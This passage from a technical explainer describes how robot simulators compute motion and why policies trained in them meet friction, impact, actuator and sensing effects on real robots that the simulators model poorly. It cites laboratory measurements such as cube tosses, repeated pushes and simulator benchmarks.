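# Physical constraints on robots that training in simulation does not capture

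## What a robot simulator computes and what it leaves out

A robot simulator is a program that computes, in small time steps, how a robot and its surroundings move and what readings the robot's sensors produce. Engineers use simulators to check designs and, increasingly, to train robots. In training, a learning algorithm uses repeated practice on simulated robots to produce a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into commands, which engineers then load onto a real robot. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) credit this approach with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, robotic hands that handle objects and drones that outrace human champions.

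More computing power allows more simulated practice, so robotics could advance at the pace of computing if what a policy learns in simulation still works on a real robot. Real robots meet friction that varies across a floor, motors that heat up, batteries that run down and people who react. How fast robots' physical abilities can improve depends partly on how large these effects are and how many of them better models or more training can remove.

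### One time step

The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, shows the order of operations in code. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, does the same for a framework that trains robots on graphics processors (GPUs). The two sequences are similar.

In a walking robot with a motor at each joint, the policy reads the latest sensor values and outputs a command for every joint, often the angle the joint should move to. The software can clip values outside a permitted range. Commands usually come less often than physics steps. For example, with a command every 20 milliseconds and a physics step of 5 milliseconds, each command applies for four steps.

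An actuator model then converts the command into a turning force, or torque. (An actuator is a motor with its gears and drive electronics.) A common model behaves like a spring with a damper:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $q^{*}$ the commanded angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed, while $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the stiffness and damping. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pulls. Isaac Lab also offers motor models that are closer to real hardware. One delays each command by a few steps, as a real communication line does. Another lowers the available torque as the joint turns faster, but leaves out the motor's internal electrical and mechanical dynamics. A third replaces the formula with a neural network, which engineers can train on recordings from a real motor.

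Next, the engine finds which bodies touch, generally using simplified shapes, and a solver computes the contact forces that keep the feet from sinking into the floor and resist sliding. MuJoCo runs the search for touching bodies earlier, at the start of the step, because the search depends only on positions. Such position-dependent calculations typically take most of the processor time.

With the forces in hand, the engine solves the equation of motion, which the MuJoCo manual writes as

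$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{\mathsf T} f$$

This is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for many linked bodies. $M$ describes how the robot's mass is distributed, $\dot v$ is the acceleration, $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself, and $J^{\mathsf T} f$ converts the contact forces $f$ into their effect on the joints. The engine then advances the simulation by a short interval $h$. In the simplest scheme, it adds $h\dot v$ to the velocity and $h$ times the velocity to the position. Shorter intervals bring the result closer to continuous motion but take more computing time.

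Finally, the simulator computes sensor readings. For example, it renders a camera image or derives an accelerometer value from the change in velocity between steps, and designers can add noise or drift. These readings can also be simplified. Isaac Lab's simulated laser scanner takes all its measurements at one instant, whereas a real rotating scanner takes them one after another while the robot moves.

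The training software scores the outcome with a numerical reward, returns the robot to its start if it has fallen, and passes the new readings to the policy. The cycle then repeats. MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, so two copies with the same complete state and the same commands produce identical motion, but no laboratory can copy the complete state of a real robot.

### Thousands of robots at once

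Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The policy starts with more or less random commands, and after each batch of steps the algorithm adjusts it to make commands that led to higher reward more likely. A single robot would gather experience far too slowly, so the software runs thousands of copies in parallel under one shared policy, often on different ground or with different pushes, and pools their data.

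Older systems calculated the physics on CPUs and updated the network on a GPU, and lost much time copying data between the two. *Isaac Gym* (2021) ran both on the GPU, which allowed tens of thousands of environments to run at once on one chip. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that training a policy on many tasks together takes hours on a single GPU, compared with days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores. With 16,384 environments on eight GPUs, Isaac Lab ran over 900,000 steps per second on a grasping task and over 1.6 million on a task in which an arm opens a drawer, including learning time. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

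If each step simulates a fiftieth of a second, 900,000 steps equal five hours of practice for every second of real time. Neither task used cameras, and rendering images slows the simulation considerably.

Training times have fallen accordingly. The recipe in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) needs one consumer GPU, and its policies ran on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, reached a performance target for walking in 0.77 minutes on four data-centre GPUs, 12.3 times faster than one of the algorithms from that recipe on a single GPU. The extra hardware explains only part of the gain, since the new method also needed an eighth as many simulated steps.

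Experience on real robots has no such multiplier. "One minute of data takes one minute of real time," says Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in an article by Radcliffe and Green (2026). The total amount of data is roughly the number of robots times the hours each one runs, minus the time lost to failures, repairs and putting objects back in place.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured some of these losses on a home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and out again, so that each task reset the scene for the other. In a ten-minute pilot session, the arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts. Failed attempts took 56% of the policies' running time, and a person had to step in once. One policy worked from the arm's home position but failed five times out of five when each attempt began where the last had ended. It worked again once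 the researchers made the arm return home between attempts. In five later sessions, totalling 51 minutes, failures took 27% of the running time under one rule for choosing the next attempt and 36% under another, but the difference was too uncertain to favour either rule. The same kinds of loss occur on other machines, though results from one cheap arm and one cube are little guide to the percentages there.

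Repairs are one thing a simulator leaves out. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes having to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors on a small four-legged robot because random exploration strained it. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that a grasping system's performance dropped by 5% within 800 grasps as its fingers degraded. On a real robot, a person or an automated system must also judge whether each attempt succeeded. According to *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), many studies of learning on real robots therefore picked tasks in which success is easy to detect and the scene is easy to reset, so their results overstate how well the robots would do at ordinary work.

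Language models avoided this problem because people had already written the text. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that records of touch, force and failure do not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Leading robot models now use about 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A cluster that simulates five hours every second would pass 20,000 hours in 67 minutes. Simulated hours are not equivalent to real ones, however, because they contain only what the program's equations allow, while real recordings contain actual contact and camera images.

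### The reality gap and the performance gap

The usefulness of an hour of simulation depends on two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one in physics, sensing and actuation. The performance gap is the difference between a single policy's results in simulation and on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues give a formula for each.

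They divide the reality gap mainly into a part for dynamics (how things move) and a part for perception (what the sensors report):

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

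In the dynamics formula, $s$ is a state that the real robot gets into and $a$ is a command that it receives there. $T_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction of what happens next and $T_{\text{real}}$ is what does happen, each as a set of possible outcomes with probabilities. $D$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states and commands of the real system, so an error counts only if it affects situations that arise on the real robot. The perception formula makes the same comparison for sensor readings $O$ in a given state. The survey leaves the choice of $D$ open, so the reality gap has no standard unit and figures from different studies can rarely be compared.

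For the performance gap, let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that the policy $\pi$ collects on average, with later rewards counting somewhat less than early ones. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

If the gap is measured in success rates instead of rewards, a policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated trials and 70% of real ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, a policy that fails every trial, both simulated and real, has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the real score.

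A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that an exact simulation of the world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, since a policy can transfer from an inaccurate simulator if it tolerates the error. Suppose the simulated floor has a coefficient of friction of 0.8, meaning that a foot can push sideways with up to 0.8 times the force pressing it down, and the real floor has a coefficient of 0.5. A gait that never needs more than 0.4 works on both floors, but one that needs 0.7 works in simulation and slips on the real floor.

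Reinforcement learning can also teach a robot to exploit flaws in the simulated physics, because it rewards any behaviour that scores well. However, in experiments the survey reviews, controllers that plan with a model of the world did better when the model was accurate near good behaviour than when it aimed for uniform accuracy. Accuracy seems to matter most in the situations the robot encounters during its task.

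Two further measures from the survey help to tell the gaps apart. Replay error tests the simulator directly by feeding it the commands from a real run and averaging the squared distance between the simulated and real paths. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient measures, across many policies, how consistently those that score higher in simulation also score higher on hardware. If it is near 1, engineers can use the simulator to choose between designs, even if all its scores are too high. If it is near 0, they have to check most changes on a physical robot, so simulation saves little time.

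### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to dozens of sources. The table lists those that matter most for physical work and how simulators usually simplify each one. Some simulators model particular sources more accurately, as Isaac Lab does with motors.

| Source | Usual assumption in simulators | What real robots meet |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies that touch at points, with simplified friction | Materials deform; friction changes with sliding speed; surfaces stick, slip and separate |
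| Actuators | Torque follows the command at once and in proportion | Lag, slack in the gears, dead zones near zero speed, hidden filters and current limits |
| Battery | No battery model; full power at all times | Voltage drops with load, temperature and age, and takes peak torque down with it |
| Heat | Constant properties | Temperature alters motors, sensors and batteries |
| Wear | Parts stay as new | Stiffness, slack and vibration change with use |
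| Sensing | Ideal readings plus random noise of fixed size | Errors depend on distance, surface, light and motion, and persist over time |
| Human behaviour | Preset movements and basic reactions | People act according to context, and often irrationally |
| Random variation of surroundings | None, or simple random noise; tidy layouts | Debris, uneven ground, patchy friction, turbulent air |

The survey sorts sources of error by where they enter the robot's loop of sensing and acting. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) similarly groups the remedies under state, action, transition and reward. A different division, by what it takes to remove each error, matters for the pace of progress.

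Simulators leave out some effects that are easy to model. The simplest is command delay, which only requires the program to store each command for a few steps before applying it. MuJoCo's manual describes another. If a finger presses into soft material, withdraws faster than the material recovers and presses again, the second push meets a dent. The manual gives equations for this, but the engine omits them for efficiency and treats every object as having recovered its shape. Once someone adds such an effect to a simulator, every later user of that program can include it with little extra work. Isaac Lab describes how the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, modelled the actuator delays and torque limits of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. The resulting policy ran at up to 5.2 metres per second, nearly three times the robot's default limit, with no further training on the real machine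 (zero-shot transfer). The team also used an evolutionary search to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, so the result was not due to the motor models alone.

Simulators include other effects in their equations, but with unknown parameters. Engineers must supply values such as the friction coefficient, the mass of a load and the damping of a joint. They can estimate these values by measuring the real robot (system identification), or vary them during training so that the policy tolerates a range (domain randomization). Measurement cannot always determine the values. For example, when an arm pushes a block across a table, a heavier block and a rougher table can produce the same motion, so a recording of the motion alone does not show which value is wrong. The right value may also differ between two robots of the same model, or change on one robot over a year. More computing power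 allows training over wider ranges, but it does not reveal the true value.

Some effects are unpredictable in detail, such as a gust of wind, a loose stone underfoot or a person's next movement. Better equations do not help much, because small differences in the starting conditions can grow exponentially over many time steps. The MuJoCo manual warns of this even for its own deterministic simulations. A simulator can still vary these effects so that a policy can learn to notice a slip and recover from it, but this works only if the simulated variation resembles the real kind. The usual random noise does not reproduce how real disturbances are correlated in space and time, as when a wet patch covers several footsteps in a row.

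One physical effect can fall under all three headings. Many simulators omit friction's dependence on speed, someone must measure the friction coefficient, and no one can map in advance how friction varies from spot to spot. A battery's voltage drop under load is fairly easy to model roughly, but how that drop depends on the battery's age and past use is much harder to determine.

### Kinds of evidence

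Laboratory measurements give the size of a single effect, such as the friction between two surfaces or the warming of one motor, under controlled conditions, but they do not show whether the effect spoils a task. To find out, researchers run the same policy in simulation and on hardware, which measures the performance gap but seldom identifies its cause. Comparing methods gives better evidence of the cause. If adding a motor model to the simulator halves the gap, the missing motor behaviour probably accounted for much of it.

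Trials with people and tests across many rooms and workplaces include variation that laboratories exclude, but they generally have few participants or sites. Records of competitions and of robots at work cover long hours of operation, breakdowns and rescues of robots by people, although the operators often decide what to publish. Scaling studies relate performance to the amount of data or computing power, and forecasts extend these trends beyond the years measured so far.

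## Laboratory measurements of friction and impact

Robots walk, grip and push through forces between touching surfaces. Most simulators compute these forces from a few simple rules, which laboratories can test directly. Researchers throw a cube, push a block or strike a box, record what happens, and then simulate the same event.

### The rules of contact

The force at a contact has two parts. The normal force $f_n$ pushes the two surfaces apart, and friction $f_t$ acts along them. If $\phi$ is the gap between the bodies, then

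$$\phi \ge 0,\qquad f_n \ge 0,\qquad \phi\, f_n = 0$$

Solid bodies cannot overlap, so the gap between them is never negative. Dry surfaces push but do not pull, so the normal force is never negative either. The gap and the force also cannot both be positive, so the floor supports a robot's foot only when the foot is touching it.

Friction follows Coulomb's law, in which $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $v_t$ the sliding velocity:

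$$|f_t| \le \mu f_n \ \text{ (sticking)},\qquad f_t = -\mu f_n \frac{v_t}{|v_t|} \ \text{ (sliding)}$$

While the surfaces stick, friction takes whatever value prevents sliding, up to the limit $\mu f_n$. If preventing sliding would take more force than that, the surfaces slide, and friction stays at the limit and opposes the motion. Modeling a collision also requires the coefficient of restitution, which is the rebound speed divided by the approach speed. A value of 0 means no bounce, which engineers call an inelastic impact.

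Under the rules of rigid contact and friction, motion changes abruptly. A rigid foot that hits a rigid floor instantly loses its downward speed. Friction reverses as soon as the direction of sliding does, and a slightly larger load can set a stuck object moving. A small error in one parameter can change the whole outcome near one of these abrupt changes but may have no effect far from it.

Suppose two fingers of a gripper press on a 0.5 kg object from opposite sides, each with force $F$. Gravity pulls the object down with 4.9 N and each finger can hold up at most $\mu F$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, so the grip holds only if $2\mu F > 4.9$ N. At 6 N per finger, a coefficient of 0.5 provides up to 6 N of friction, which is enough to hold the object. A coefficient of 0.35 provides only 4.2 N, so the object slips and accelerates downward at about a seventh of the rate of free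 fall. The threshold between holding and slipping is a coefficient of about 0.41. If the arm accelerates upward at 3 metres per second squared, the fingers need 6.4 N of friction, and the object slips even at a coefficient of 0.5. Pressing with 10 N per finger would hold the object still at either coefficient.

Coulomb's law is an approximation. *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (Jiang, Sun and Liu, 2018) cites earlier work in which friction also depended on sliding speed, vibration, past sliding and how long the surfaces had rested together. Inside a robot's gearboxes, friction also changes with temperature. Researchers have proposed many replacements for Coulomb's law, but none is the most accurate in every situation. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning the friction rule from data while keeping the conditions on gap and normal force exact.

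### How simulators approximate the rules

A simulator has to find the forces at all contacts together, because a push at one contact changes the load on the others. With rigid bodies and the exact rules, this calculation is slow, and with friction it can have more than one answer. For example, the rules allow a rigid block in a rigid slot of exactly its own width either to jam, with large forces from both walls and enough friction to carry its weight, or to slide down with no force from either wall. Jiang and colleagues warn that the computed forces can differ drastically with the solution method and its initial guess.

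Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, describe how three popular simulators get around these difficulties.

Drake lets bodies overlap slightly and treats the overlap as a compressed spring with damping:

$$f_n = k\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta)\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the depth of the overlap, $\dot\delta$ the rate at which it grows, $k$ the stiffness and $b$ the damping. The force drops to zero when the bodies separate. At a stiffness of 10,800 N/m, a 0.37 kg cube balanced on one corner sinks into the table by a third of a millimetre. Drake also replaces the sudden switch between sticking and sliding with a smooth curve, so friction grows from zero as sliding speeds up. At each time step, its solver repeats the calculation until the forces converge.

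MuJoCo relaxes the condition that the gap and the force cannot both be positive. It sets the acceleration into the surface, $a_n$, to roughly

$$a_n \approx d\,(-k\delta - b\dot\delta) + (1-d)\,a_0$$

where $a_0$ is the acceleration without any contact and $d$ is a weight close to 1. The forces then come from a convex optimization problem, a type that has a single solution here and that computers solve quickly. The price is some unphysical behaviour. Other researchers have seen objects in MuJoCo glide at a small distance from each other, or creep slowly where they should stick.

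Bullet treats the bodies as rigid. It solves one contact at a time while holding the others fixed, and goes through the contacts in repeated rounds. It can stop after a set number of rounds even if the forces have not settled, and it then uses a spring and damper to push overlapping bodies apart.

Computing time matters when a training run needs billions of steps. Very stiff contacts require very short time steps, so roboticists often choose the stiffness that makes the simulation fastest. Acosta and colleagues observe that these roboticists may be only dimly aware of the realism they give up.

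### Cube tosses and robot landings

To measure how realistic the simulation was, Acosta and colleagues used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the recorded position and velocity, and searched for the friction coefficient, stiffness and damping that brought the simulated paths closest to the real ones. They also had an independent measurement of friction from a tilt test, in which the experimenter tilts the surface until the object slides. The friction coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which sliding starts. It was 0.18, which corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees.

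| Simulator | Best-fitting coefficient of friction | Average position error (% of cube width) | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 | 16.5° |

The best-fitting coefficient for the same cube on the same table is thus 0.10 in one program and 0.36 in another, and none of the three fitted values matches the tilt test. The fitted coefficient also compensates for the program's other errors. For instance, MuJoCo's softened contacts last longer than real ones and have lower peak forces, which changes how much a cube slides after landing. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each contact model needs its own coefficient for this reason. The error in all three programs rose markedly as the coefficient moved away from its best value.

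A value fitted to one kind of motion may therefore be wrong for another. If these two materials met in the gripper example, the calculated grip force would be 13.6 N per finger using the tilt test's coefficient, 24.5 N using Drake's fitted value, and 6.8 N using Bullet's. The real object would fall at 6.8 N. This problem also affects domain randomization, since an engineer who trusts the tilt test and varies friction by 50% either way would train on coefficients from 0.09 to 0.27, which excludes the value at which Bullet best reproduces the real tosses.

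Even so, the study is largely favourable to the simulators. With only three adjustable numbers, Drake and Bullet predicted the cube's path to within about 1.5 cm on average, and all three programs captured inelastic impacts surprisingly well. Stiffness and damping hardly affected the results as long as they were high enough, so engineers don't need to measure either carefully. However, the table shows errors after tuning on these tosses, and an untuned simulator would do worse. Users could not change Isaac Gym's contact stiffness at the time, and its accuracy on the cube data was quite poor.

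Bouncing was harder to reproduce. The real cube rebounded slightly, with a coefficient of restitution of 0.125, and Drake and Bullet made it bounce too little. This added little error on most tosses, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. A cube that lands on an edge with its centre of mass almost directly above can topple either way depending on a tiny difference in speed or angle, and the two results differ by 90 degrees. This explains why the rotation errors in the table have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is larger than the average errors for Drake and Bullet. All three programs did badly on a further group of tosses, often ones in which an edge or corner scraped the table. Acosta and colleagues could not find a property that reliably distinguished these tosses.

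They also compared simulations in Drake and MuJoCo with 22 real jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They left out Bullet because it could not represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gears. To keep the robot's controller out of the comparison, they fed the simulators the motor torques recorded on the real robot and looked only at 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both simulators closely reproduced the pelvis's vertical speed, including how fast it changed during the impact.

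The errors were larger when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet. The simulated robots then twisted more than the real one, possibly because a simulated foot touches the ground only at points, which can't resist twisting the way a patch of rubber does. The jumps provide little information about friction, because the feet hardly slipped and almost any friction coefficient fit the data. The short time window was also deliberate, because unknown errors in the springs and joints would have built up over a longer one.

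### Two thousand identical pushes

Pushing an object slowly tests friction without the complication of impact. *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016) describes the largest source of such data, an experiment at MIT. An industrial robot pushed objects of several shapes across several surfaces while the researchers varied the point of contact, direction, speed and acceleration.

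Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, analysed the part of the data in which the robot repeated one push 2,000 times on each of four materials. A thin rod pushed a steel block 15 cm at 2 cm per second, then hooked into a ring on the block and dragged it back to roughly the middle, so the block began each push at a slightly different place and angle.

The 2,000 pushes produced a spread of results, which on some surfaces split into separate groups. If friction were the same at every spot and in every direction, as simulators usually assume, the starting angle would not matter and all the pushes would look identical relative to the block. The table gives the standard deviation of the results, which is the smallest error that a law with uniform friction can achieve, and the error that remained when Ma and Rodriguez used a fitted curve to predict each result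 from the starting angle.

| Surface | Rotation: uniform friction | Rotation: with starting angle | Displacement: uniform friction | Displacement: with starting angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.7° | 2.1° | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
| ABS plastic | 3.2° | 3.0° | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Delrin plastic | 1.3° | 1.3° | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.5° | 1.1° | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |

(The displacement figures are for the direction in which the block moved furthest.)

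On polyurethane, the starting angle accounted for most of the spread, probably because friction depends on the direction of sliding. For steel on plywood, Ma and Rodriguez fitted an ellipse by hand to earlier force measurements. Their values imply a coefficient between about 0.22 and 0.29, so friction is roughly a third higher in some directions than others. It also differs between forward and backward along the same line, perhaps because the wood fibres form lopsided ridges. When they simulated the experiment with this friction law, the paths spread out much as the real ones had, whereas all 500 simulated paths coincided when they used a single coefficient.

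Other researchers had modelled the same kind of variation by drawing the coefficient of friction at random. Ma and Rodriguez argue that most of this variation is regular and looks random only to someone who ignores direction. A simulator that draws a new coefficient for each practice run misses this pattern, because the floor is still equally slippery in every direction during that run. A direction-dependent law would be easy to add to the simulator, but pushing a block 2,000 times across every surface a robot might encounter, such as each kitchen table, to find the law's parameters is impractical.

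Wear also limits how well friction can be measured. On ABS and Delrin, the starting angle did little to explain the rotations. Ma and Rodriguez attribute this to surface damage from hundreds of pushes over the same area, which changed the friction while they were measuring it.

The repeated pushes also show that friction can erase small differences in starting conditions as well as enlarge them, depending on the motion. On every surface except polyurethane, the cycle of pushing and dragging kept turning the block towards the same one or two starting angles. In the simulated version on plywood, six batches that started 60 degrees apart all converged on one direction in fewer than 50 cycles. This convergence is a nuisance for anyone who collects data automatically, because the robot ends up recording the same few situations repeatedly.

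A pushed object's motion depends on how its weight is distributed as well as on friction. For *Omnipush*, Bauza, Alet and colleagues (2019) recorded 250 pushes of each of 250 objects built from magnetic aluminium pieces. They chose an ABS surface, with a friction coefficient of around 0.15, because they considered its friction consistent and its surface resistant to wear. Their random pushes would also have spread the wear more evenly than 2,000 identical ones. Adding a weight of 60 or 150 grams to one side of an object clearly changed how far and which way it turned. A camera can hardly detect such a weight, so a robot with a perfect map of the table's friction may still mispredict the push.

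### Speed after a collision

A robot that grabs a parcel without slowing down needs to predict how fast its arm will be moving just after contact. In *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, van Steen, Stokbroekx and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions from AGX Dynamics, an industrial physics engine that resolves each collision within a single time step and needs no stiffness values. They measured the friction coefficients with a force gauge and assumed that nothing bounces.

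The arm vibrates after the impact, and its controller corrects the speed before the vibration has died away, so the simulated speed cannot be compared directly with the real one. The team instead gave the controller a target speed for the moment after impact and recorded how much it had to correct. The controller has to speed the arm up if the target is too high and brake if it is too low. The team tried targets from 80% to 120% of the simulated value and calculated the speed at which the corrections would cancel out, which was their estimate of the true speed after impact.

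In the experiments, one arm hit and pushed an object, and two arms grabbed one between them. The objects were a 0.6 kg parcel, a 1.3 kg box of cat food and a 2.2 kg pack of juice bottles. Over 450 trials, the simulated speeds were wrong by 3.12% on average for pushing and 3.97% for grabbing. The 3.1% in the paper's abstract matches the pushing result. For the worst combination of object and movement, the simulated speed was off by 11%.

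Much of this accuracy depended on modeling the arms' fast internal control loop, which makes their motors behave as if they had about a third of their actual inertia. When the team simulated the full inertia instead, the average error over both tasks rose from 3.55% to 6.02%. The manufacturer keeps the exact inertia confidential and supplied estimates with a margin of 10%, so part of the remaining error may come from these estimates rather than the physics of impact.

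The result applies to the speed after the vibrations have settled, and the team allowed 0.6 seconds for this. During that time, the real arm first slowed more than the simulation predicted and bounced lightly against the object several times. A policy that issues a command every 20 milliseconds would issue 30 commands in that time, based on sensor readings that this kind of simulation does not reproduce.

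### Measurements of current simulators

The cube tests date from 2021, and developers have since rewritten or replaced much of the software. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested version 6.0 of NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and recent versions of two newer simulators, Genesis and Newton. For rigid bodies, Isaac Sim uses the PhysX engine, and Newton ran MuJoCo's. They filmed each experiment 20 times with motion-capture cameras, measured properties such as mass, friction and restitution, and entered the values into the simulators. They left every other setting at its default, whereas Acosta and colleagues had tuned theirs.

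The errors below are multiples of the real variation, which is the typical distance between one real run and the average of all real runs. A value below 1 means the simulator came closer to that average than a typical real run did.

| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
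| Plastic tetrahedron falling onto a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Plastic wedges and pyramids falling | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Soft foam stretching | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |

For plain sliding, two of the three simulators matched the measurements to within experimental error. But simulated friction still depends on the program. With the same measured coefficient, Newton's error on the turntable was more than a hundred times that of Isaac Sim. The slow creep that others have seen in MuJoCo might explain this, but Wang and colleagues did not test for it.

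Bounce is still a weakness, and so are sharp edges in two of the three programs. The ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because real runs of the sliding cube varied about seven times as much as those of the ball, which makes the ball's error look larger by comparison. In absolute terms, Isaac Sim's error for the ball was three to four times its error for the sliding cube.

The simulators did even worse on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which one swinging ball knocks out the ball at the far end of a row. The real cradle passed on 93% of the momentum. Isaac Sim passed on about a fifth of that and the Newton simulator about a quarter, while Genesis produced no valid run. In a real cradle the shock travels from ball to ball, but a simulator that resolves all the touching pairs in the same time step does not reproduce that sequence.

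The simulators were similarly inaccurate for soft materials. In the foam experiments, even the best simulator's error was about ten times the real variation. Isaac Sim was more accurate than Genesis when the researchers stretched a piece of satin, but when they flung it, Isaac Sim's error reached 128 times the real variation, compared with 8.5 times for Genesis. Tuning might well reduce some of these errors.

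However, contact settings tuned in one simulator do not necessarily work in another. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, recorded a real robot handling five objects and replayed its commands in MuJoCo, adjusting the contact settings until the simulated objects moved like the real ones. When they used the same settings in PhysX, the error for a kettle fell from 39 to 26 mm, but the error for a sponge rose from 25.5 to 524.6 mm because the gripper no longer lifted the sponge. A pen and a shuttlecock rolled away before the fingers closed.

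Yang and colleagues got all three objects working again by adjusting PhysX's settings. For the pen, they added damping so strong that a spinning pen would lose 63% of its speed in 2 milliseconds. No real pen behaves like this, and they accept that such values have limited physical meaning. Fitting simulator settings is still common. For example, *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fits the contact parameters of every simulator it compares to just three recordings of one cube pushed into another, and allows any coefficient of friction from 0 to 1.

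Some recent simulator releases include no comparison with real contact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Total Lagrangian Finite Element Framework for Multibody Dynamics*, present a simulator for flexible bodies. On the largest problems, it runs about ten times faster on a GPU than established programs do on a CPU, which could reduce the computing time needed to simulate bodies without assuming they are rigid. They checked its friction against textbook solutions, which confirms that the program solves its equations correctly but doesn't test whether those equations describe real surfaces.

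*GS-Playground* (2026) compares simulators on a task much like the two-finger grip. A simulated arm held a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it violently. In the paper's own engine, the arm kept hold of the object in all 90 trials. In Isaac Sim and Genesis it did so in 60 of 90, and in several variants of MuJoCo it often dropped the object. The test included no real arm, and a real gripper also drops things when shaken hard enough, so the best score is not necessarily the most realistic. The test does show that leading simulators give different results for whether a grip holds.

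### From a bench error to a failed task

Bench tests alone cannot show whether errors of this size make a robot fail, because that depends first on the margin the task allows, as it did for the two gaits on the slippery floor. MuJoCo's average error of 2.5 cm in the cube tosses would not matter for a robot that looks for the cube again before grasping it, but a much smaller error would make a robot fail if it had to push a plug into a socket with a millimetre to spare.

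It also depends on whether the robot can correct itself. A cube in flight has no controller, and the Cassie comparison deliberately left the controller out. A policy that reads its sensors 50 times a second may detect an object starting to slip and tighten the robot's grip. But feedback can make the robot perform worse if the policy has learned to rely on forces that only the simulator produces.

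The Genie Sim data suggest that fairly large contact errors can be harmless. Yang and colleagues ran policies trained on real recordings both in their simulator and on real robots, in 22 combinations of robot and task, and scored each run from 0 to 1 by the share of its stages the robot completed. Simulated and real scores differed by only 0.04 on average, although simulated objects in the replays were often one to four centimetres out of place. The agreement was already close before the calibration in the 14 combinations for which they had earlier scores. This is encouraging for ordinary picking and placing, but the developers were evaluating their own simulator. The replays were also separate from the scored tasks, so the data do not link any particular contact error to a score.

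In the sponge test, by contrast, the wrong settings turned a successful lift into a complete failure. Such errors are most likely where a small change flips the outcome, as with a grip close to its limit, a landing on an edge, or a bounce that determines where an object comes to rest. Only trials of complete policies can show whether real tasks often put robots in these situations, and some of those trials have recorded slips on hardware that the simulator did not predict.

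## Measurements of heat, battery charge and wear in working robots

Over minutes, hours or months of work, a robot's motors warm up, its batteries run down and its parts wear out, while a typical simulated robot stays as cool and strong as it was at the start.

### How a motor overheats

An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through its copper windings. The resistance of the windings turns some of the power into heat, at a rate equal to the resistance times the square of the current, so a joint that pushes twice as hard heats its motor four times as fast. The motor heats up even when nothing moves, for example when a robot stands still on bent legs.

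This heat escapes slowly through the motor's housing into the leg and the air. A hotter motor loses heat faster, so under a constant load the temperature levels off where losses equal production:

$$T(t) = T_a + R P\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

Here $T_a$ is the room temperature, $P$ is the heat produced in watts, and $R$ is the thermal resistance, the final temperature rise per watt. The thermal time constant $\tau$ is the time the motor takes to get about 63% of the way to its final temperature.

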